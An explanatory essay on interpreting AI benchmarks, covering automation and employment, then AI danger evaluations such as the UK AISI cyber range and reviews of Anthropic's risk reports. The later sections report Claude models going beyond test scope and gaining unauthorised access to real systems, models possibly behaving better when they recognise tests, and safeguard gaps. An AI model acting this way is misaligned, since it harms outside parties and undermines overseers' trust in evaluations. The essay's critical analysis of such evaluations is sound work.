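In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude that exposure indices that simply add up tasks will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also find that firms may adopt automation in sudden steps even while AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next.

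Other links between tasks favour automation. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without a person in between. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work to a person and back would cost the firm more than the loss of quality.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which links between tasks can also protect the most expert job while the less expert job that used to supply the automated task disappears. For instance, if a lawyer's judgment depends on knowing the research, the lawyer may do the research with AI and stop employing a paralegal.

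### Losing the expert tasks or the routine ones

Two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks and end up with opposite changes in employment. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the direction depends on whether automation removes the tasks that need the most expertise or the least. If it removes the easy ones, fewer people are qualified for what is left, so wages rise and employment falls. If it removes the hard ones, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall.

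They tested this on more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found both patterns. Accounting clerks lost much of their simpler work, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to "lower wages, but many more drivers".

In a course at MIT (2026), Autor gives the example of an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks to automation. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. If they are the inexpert ones, wages rise and employment stays level or falls. The direction of employment or wages therefore can't be predicted from the 25% figure alone. The findings come from earlier technologies, though, most of which could not take over expert and inexpert tasks in the same job at once, as a language model might.

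### New tasks and the cost of adoption

Automation can also create work that no O\*NET list or benchmark contains yet. For example, people now supervise chatbots and handle the complaints they can't resolve. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) consider new products and tasks the strongest way technology raises demand for workers, and acknowledge that data on AI use in existing tasks mostly don't capture this effect. But the new tasks may be automated too, or may go to different people from those who lost the old ones.

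Adopting AI also costs money. Suppose a company spends $500,000 to connect an agent to its systems and retrain its staff, and the agent saves $50 for every hour of work it takes over. To recover the money within a year, the company needs the agent to take over 10,000 hours of work, or about five full-time jobs. A bank with thousands of people answering telephones would go ahead, but a law firm with two paralegals would wait until somebody sold a finished product. This is one reason employment can stay steady for some time after AI becomes able to do the work, so steady employment doesn't show that the jobs are safe.

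### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. A benchmark result supported his prediction a year later. CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

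Ten years after the prediction, the United States has too few radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises Mousa's article, reports that American training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists' pay had risen 48% since 2015.

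The inference from CheXNet's pneumonia test to radiologists' jobs relied on several false premises. The test covered only one disease. Models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest includes talking to patients and teaching.

Automating the 36% of radiologists' time spent reading scans could still reduce employment. If AI read every scan instantly and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could handle 1.56 times as much work, and hospitals would need 36% fewer of them if demand did not grow. Demand has grown, partly because the population is ageing. The shortage of radiologists therefore shows that AI has not replaced them so far, but not that AI created demand for them. Their rising pay may also reflect the limited number of training places.

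Others have overgeneralized from the same case in the opposite direction. A CNN headline calls the job "the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers". One well-paid, heavily regulated profession with a growing number of patients can't establish that for workers in general. It may not even settle the future of radiology. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, arguing that AI is not ready to do so at scale. If the technology became good enough, the remaining obstacle would be regulation, which governments can change.

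### Call centres

Call centres are a harder test for the view that jobs are safe, because much of the work is conversations that a chatbot can attempt from start to finish. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009 are the only ones in which employment was lower than a year earlier.

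In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring would not explain that difference, so AI is a plausible cause. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to websites and apps.

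Meanwhile, Philippine contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Either figure could support a confident headline about AI and call centres.

The global decline is compatible with growth in the Philippines. The decline started in rich countries, and some of their work may have moved to the Philippines. The Philippine total also includes back-office work that Revelio Labs may not count. AI could even have helped the Philippine industry grow by making it easier to serve customers abroad. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington's suggestion that something similar is now happening with labour.

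The demand formula also gives different results for a country and for the world. A Philippine company that cuts its prices can take contracts from competitors elsewhere, so it faces a high elasticity of demand. Global demand is less elastic, because customers won't complain much more just because complaints are cheaper to answer. *where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls really is fixed, and puts the cost of each call at $2 to $10 for a person and pennies for an AI agent. Studies that find growing employment at firms or in regions that use AI don't show that employment grows overall, since some of that growth may come at the expense of rivals.

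A 2025 study found that AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues is fixed, 13% fewer workers are needed. An agent that resolves issues by itself would reduce the number of workers needed by far more. But according to the LessWrong post, some companies that replaced their staff soon rehired people because the technology was immature and customers preferred human beings.

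Growth in the Philippines also doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The Straits Times notes that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that hiring might otherwise have been stronger. The industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, although the original target would have required growth of almost 10% a year and may simply have been too optimistic.

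Even a small fall in total employment can leave the affected workers with lower pay. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of people who leave call centres for other work reach fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

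Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is the best-known evidence that AI may already be reducing employment. The Stanford economists use records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. In the August 2026 version, they find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

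The 19% figure is a relative difference between two groups of occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to its starting level, employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than in the rest (0.89 compared with 1.10). Total employment in the age group fell by 2%. Across all ages, even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The same paper therefore contains evidence against the claim that AI has caused mass job losses, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this as the first of their six facts.

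The decline came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was level or rising in occupations where people used it more as an assistant. This pattern is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

Other evidence in the paper weakens the case. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. They can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, since education might be a separate cause or might be the reason an occupation is exposed. The gap is also much larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey,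 too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services.

Timing is the main point of dispute. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues find in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the risk of claiming unemployment benefits in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off when AI should have been raising it. The rise follows interest rates, and once Frank and colleagues account for these, the period after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet also question whether AI explains the weakness in entry-level jobs, and point to rising interest rates.

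But benefit claims are a poor measure of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, and also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. However, the job records end in December 2024, before most companies had capable AI agents.

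Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and then declined relative to others. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at roughly their earlier relative position. If the end of the boom explained the whole decline, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8, although that measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may not fit office work well.

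Government records give some independent support. In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. Hiring dropped immediately, which is surprising because few companies were using the technology yet. Employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, or something else may have started the decline.

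Some studies find little effect or a positive one. Frank and colleagues report that surveys and official records in Denmark show no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone uses chatbots. Lodefalk and colleagues, writing in ProMarket, found little evidence of fewer jobs overall but did find slower hiring of the youngest workers. In FAI's *The Bottom Rung*, each standard deviation of exposure to AI was associated with about 7% more output and 4% more employment in local American industries. By the demand formula, that would require an elasticity above 2, which is more plausible for an industry in one state than for the whole country.

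Effects can also vary widely between kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance market where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. The average effect across all these workers could be close to zero.

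The evidence is now fairly strong that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but weaker that AI is the main reason. None of these studies shows a large fall in total employment.

### When a whole occupation could disappear

AI's ability to do a job's tasks doesn't mean the job will disappear, because demand can grow, bottlenecks can remain and new work can appear. But a job isn't safe just because it also includes tasks AI can't do, since those may need only a few people. For example, if AI makes 60% of a job ten times as fast and demand doesn't grow, an employer with ten workers needs only five, even though each remaining job still includes plenty of work that only a person can do.

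For an occupation to disappear, AI would have to do everything its customers pay for, or employers would have to give the remaining tasks to someone else. Lift operators lost their occupation once passengers could press the buttons themselves. AI's output would also have to be reliable enough that nobody in the occupation needed to check it, and AI would have to cost less than wages, including the cost of adoption. Customers would have to accept the service without a person, and the law would have to allow it. Any new tasks in the field would have to go to AI or to other occupations.

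Until those conditions hold, automation can increase employment, so past growth is a poor guide to the future. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and AI costs 5% of what the work originally cost. The price then covers the remaining human hours and the AI.

| Human hours left per unit of work | Price, compared with the original | Work sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 51% | 2.7 times | 1.26 times |
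| 10% | 15% | 17 times | 1.72 times |
| 1% | 6% | 68 times | 0.68 times |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 87 times | 0.09 times |

Employment rises by 72% as the hours needed per unit of work fall to a tenth, because each cut in hours makes the work much cheaper and so increases demand. After that, the price can hardly fall further because most of it is now the cost of AI, so further cuts in hours reduce employment. Few markets could grow 17-fold, so in practice employment would probably start falling earlier.

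An economist made a similar exception in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, predicting that most jobs would be reasonably safe unless AI leapt to "sort of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which could do nearly any intellectual work). Someone choosing a 30-year career in radiology has to judge how likely that leap is, and ten years of rising pay don't show how likely it is.

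## From test results to claims about danger

AI developers and governments also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. People turn these results into claims about danger much as they turn office-work scores into claims about jobs. A model that passes a hacking test may be unable to break into a real company's network, just as one that passes a paralegal test may be unable to do a paralegal's job. Even if a model can break into real networks, the number of break-ins also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want and how well companies defend themselves.

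Reliability matters less to a criminal than to an employer. A model that gets 5% of its memos right is useless to a law firm, but a criminal whose model succeeds in 5% of its attacks can target 100 companies and ignore the 95 failures. A low score is therefore less reassuring on a hacking test than on a test of office work.

### Capability, uplift, propensity, safeguards and risk

People who call a model dangerous may mean several things. Capability is what the model can do under test conditions. Uplift is the measured difference that access to the model makes to what attackers achieve. Propensity is how likely the model is to do something harmful that nobody asked for. Safeguards are measures that block misuse or harmful actions, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or monitoring users' accounts. Risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size.

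| | How evaluators test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Give the model a harmful task with safeguards off | Whether anyone could and would use the model this way |
| Uplift | Give some people the model, and compare them with people who don't have it | Whether the participants resemble real attackers |
| Propensity | Give the model ordinary work with chances to overstep its limits | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |
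| Safeguards | Have testers try to get around them | Whether attackers know tricks the testers missed |

The table has no row for risk because no single test measures it. An estimate of risk has to combine all four rows with evidence about attackers, victims and damage.

The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59%, and was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra was more capable but also harder to misuse and less likely to overstep, so these results alone can't show whether its release made the world more dangerous.

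The refusal rate is also easy to misread. The share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But if an attacker tries ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 59%, though account monitoring could stop the attacker before the tenth attempt. Safeguards also work only while they are running. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons.

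An invented example shows that the same capability can lead to different levels of risk. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack one company a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model doubles a group's chance of success to a fifth, but safeguards keep all but 25 of the groups from using it. The expected harm rises to $12.5 million. Now suppose the model also enables attacks by 300 groups that used to lack the skill, and a quarter of them get past the safeguards. Those 75 groups add another $15 million, for a total of $27.5 million. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

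### How often models overstep

Rates of bad behaviour vary enormously with the denominator. In a UK government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The test was meant to measure capability, but it provided evidence about propensity.

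Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

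A writer could use these figures to report that Claude oversteps in one run out of five, one in 47,000 or one in 120 million. None of these is the rate in ordinary use. The highest comes from a single hacking challenge with safeguards off, and the lowest includes many transcripts in which the model could not have reached a real system. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which the model could have overstepped, but that is hard to count.

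The incidents also differ in what they imply about the model. In the four cases, Anthropic's testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. The harm was real, but a model that harms a target it believes is simulated shows less willingness to cause real harm than one that knows the target is real. METR (2026) therefore grades incidents separately on how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond the user's limits.

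### The UK's simulated company network

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI builds ranges because simpler hacking puzzles are unrealistic and poorly represent defensive monitoring. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted weak route for models to find.

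The models received a goal and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

The test conditions AISI disclosed matter as much as the score. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest list. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, for technical reasons, one standard Windows protection. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

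Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most companies have, so it offered fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

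The result is strong evidence that these models can find and use a route into a well-defended network without help, even when nobody put the route there. It also shows rapid progress, since a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April. A model with a true success rate of 78% on Zero Energy would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so a model that does this probably has a high success rate there. But 12 runs on one network are little evidence of how the model would do on others.

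AISI also concluded that its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating describes a capability, though the word can sound like a warning of imminent attacks. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out this level, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the model had reached it.

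The headlines went further. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) told Polish readers that ChatGPT had broken British security in five hours, after experts had spent months building it. AISI tested a pre-release model without its cyber safeguards, a version ChatGPT users don't have, and the "British security" was a simulation. The fastest run took five hours, but the median was 15.4 hours. Constantin (2026) also used the fastest time in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, though the article gives the median too. The comparison with months of building is also meaningless, as Thesis9 points out, because it compares the time needed to create a test with the time needed to pass it. A fair comparison would need results from human attackers on the same network, which AISI didn't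 provide.

A headline saying that AI can now break into real companies would depend on several more premises. Attackers would have to obtain the model without its safeguards or get around them, and they would need a starting position as good as the one the setup error provided. The company's staff would also have to miss the intrusion or respond too late, and in the median run they would have had 15 hours to notice it. Some of these premises are probably true for some companies, especially small ones with no security staff. AISI plans to isolate the effect of the starting position by testing models both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

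The test also can't show how much the models would help a human attacker, because AISI didn't measure this uplift. The models might do little more than speed up an expert, but they might enable a beginner to attack companies for the first time.

### Time horizons in forecasts of dangerous AI

Some claims about danger concern models that don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has used METR's time horizons to estimate when such models will arrive. Its forecasting model extends the trend until AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then estimates how much that would speed up research into even more capable systems.

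The predicted date of the first Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. In a METR note, Kwa warned that this parameter alone can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that researchers have little data on it.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the last. Then *n* doublings take

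*d*(1 − *gⁿ*)/(1 − *g*) months,

or simply *dn* if *g* is 1. The table uses a first doubling of six months.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 16 months | 3.3 years |
| the same time | 18 months | 5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 20 months | 8 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than four months apart. That difference is hard to detect when the estimate of a single model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. By the tenth doubling, they are almost five years apart. If *g* stays below 1, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI able to do any intellectual work would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it.

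This uncertainty doesn't favour late dates. Someone who dismisses a forecast of 2028 because it rests on an uncertain parameter has no better grounds for predicting 2050.

In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward, mainly because of a different kind of evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speedup from AI alone at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

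All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces METR's figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), then AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But several of METR's simpler methods, including one based on Anthropic's figures for how much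 research it has automated, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is more definite than the odds the post gives. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. The forecast concerns capability. Even if the date is right, Lifland and colleagues also need their separate claim that companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims in order to conclude that the result would be catastrophic. That claim concerns propensity and safeguards, and trends in time horizons or research speed cannot establish it.

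### From "no danger found" to "safe"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because a test found no danger. A failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

A clean result is more reassuring if the test was likely to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the tendency 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would catch it 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9%. Detection would be less likely if the model recognised tests and behaved better during them. Anthropic's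 *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own argument.

In that report Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in its previous report to low. Misaligned models are those that act on aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made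 them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

"METR agrees that Anthropic's models are low-risk" would be an accurate headline, but it would leave out the reason for the rating. If a model is low-risk because it can't do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. The conclusion might last longer if the model were low-risk because its developer had reliably trained it to behave well.

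Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so there is little sign that the company softened them. But reviewers who work only from a company's own account can find gaps in its argument more easily than problems the company overlooked.

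METR reached a similarly mixed view of another danger, that AI could automate AI research and make progress hard to control. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer settle the question because models had reached the top of the scale.

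### Danger claims as marketing

Some critics think that talk of dangerous AI mostly serves the companies that sell it. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that such warnings hype the technology and focus on imagined future minds instead of harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same sales pitch. Investors who believe that a product could destroy civilisation may also conclude that it can do office work such as writing reports.

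This incentive is a good reason to distrust danger claims that only the developer can check, but not to dismiss Zero Energy. AISI doesn't sell AI models, and it published the conditions that weaken its result along with the result. It does have some interest in finding dangers, since that is why the government funds it, but this can't explain why two models succeeded in every completed run while a third always failed. It is harder now than in 2023 to argue that such abilities are imaginary.

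Dismissing claims of danger as marketing can also distort test results. In May 2026, ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. AISI considered the difference within the margin of error, so "ahead" was unjustified. The scores don't support "hyped up" either. A rival's similar score shows that Mythos was not uniquely capable, but the existence of two such models is no reason to worry less about hacking.

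A company loses sales when it restricts a product, which is some evidence that its danger claims aren't only advertising. OpenAI, for example, offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users. But exclusivity can also attract customers, so the restrictions don't prove that the company believes its claims.

Evaluators' main reply is that real-world proof arrives too late to be useful. Events in autumn 2026 give them some support. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that cyberattacks had not yet risen to match intelligence agencies' June warnings. Two months later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Anyone who had taken the quiet summer as evidence of safety would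 have had very little time to prepare.

However, those attacks don't confirm the result from Zero Energy. According to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, largely through widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. When the NCSC responded to AISI's result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it was asking organisations to prepare for something criminals had not yet been seen to do.

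Preparing for an attack can still be sensible. If better defences cost a company $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, they are worth buying once the chance of the attack exceeds 5%. A test result can justify the purchase by raising the estimated chance above that level, even if it doesn't prove that the attack will happen. But the same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution if the assumed harm is large enough. If the loss were $20 trillion, the $1 million would be worth spending once the chance exceeded one in 20 million, and no existing test can distinguish a chance that small from zero.

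## How evaluators can report results to people outside research

A benchmark result usually passes through several versions before it reaches the public. Researchers write a paper and shorten it to an abstract. Their organisation announces the result in a post or press release, often with a chart that people share without the text. Journalists then write articles, and editors write the headlines. Each version has less room than the one before, and qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them.

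Suppose a paper reports that a model completes half of the software tasks that take a newcomer to the project an hour. Someone posting about the paper might leave out that the hour is a newcomer's time, a reporter might then drop the word "software", and an editor writing the headline might omit that the model failed half the tasks. The headline would then read "AI can do an hour's work", even though nobody made anything up.

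### How METR's graph lost its qualifications

METR's time-horizon graph plots the release dates of AI models against the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the graph, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and the results generalised to real software work. They found little sign of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they could not rule out slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

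METR announced the paper in a post with the same title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In the summary at the top, METR predicted that in under five years agents would independently complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks, but it left out the 50% success rate and the condition about real work. In the conclusion, it also left out the limit to software and predicted AI "capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects" by the end of the decade if the trend continued. METR was more careful in the middle of the post, where it explained the success rate and acknowledged that the best agents could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

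In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised most of the paper's wording but complained that METR had dropped the qualifications from its blog and tweets. By then people on social media were using the graph to predict that AI would soon handle most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. Marcus and Davis are right about the post's conclusion but less fair to the rest of the post, since the summary specified software and the middle covered several of the limits.

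General news coverage followed in July 2025, after an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Telkom University's *large language models are improving exponentially* (2025) reproduces part of the article, including the statement that "the capabilities of key LLMs are doubling every seven months" and a chart in which models do worse on messier tasks. A blog post, *LLM Benchmarking Shows Capabilities Doubling Every 7 Months* (2025), repeated the magazine's line that by 2030 these models "may do a month's work in just hours". Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025), a news item of a few sentences from the same day, mentioned neither software nor the 50% success rate. It included one researcher's warning against naive extrapolation but ended by suggesting that eventually "you might not need human workers". Within four months, a result about software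 tasks was being reported as a general claim about ability, with a hint about its effect on jobs.

Even for software, doubling an AI system's time horizon does not mean doubling its ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

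By early 2026 many journalists knew about the problem. In February, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR's Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph", and Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, expected the caveats to get lost in the hype whatever METR did.

Later coverage partly supports Kwa. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, says near the top that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Further down, it explains that a model fails at tasks of the stated length as often as it succeeds, and that a business with that success rate would not last long. A New York Times article from April, republished as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), correctly says that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.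 But it also describes the doubling as applying to tasks that agents complete "reliably", and gives METR's latest estimate for programmers as a speed-up of about 20%. METR had reported time savings of 18% for one group and 4% for another, both with intervals that included zero.

People can also keep using a number after it has been corrected. METR fixed a mistake in its calculations on March 3, 2026, and two days later Cotra gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. On March 17, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026), an article about how the chart loses precision as it spreads, still used the figure of more than 14 hours that METR had announced in February. The difference is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which Thompson's introduction also left out.

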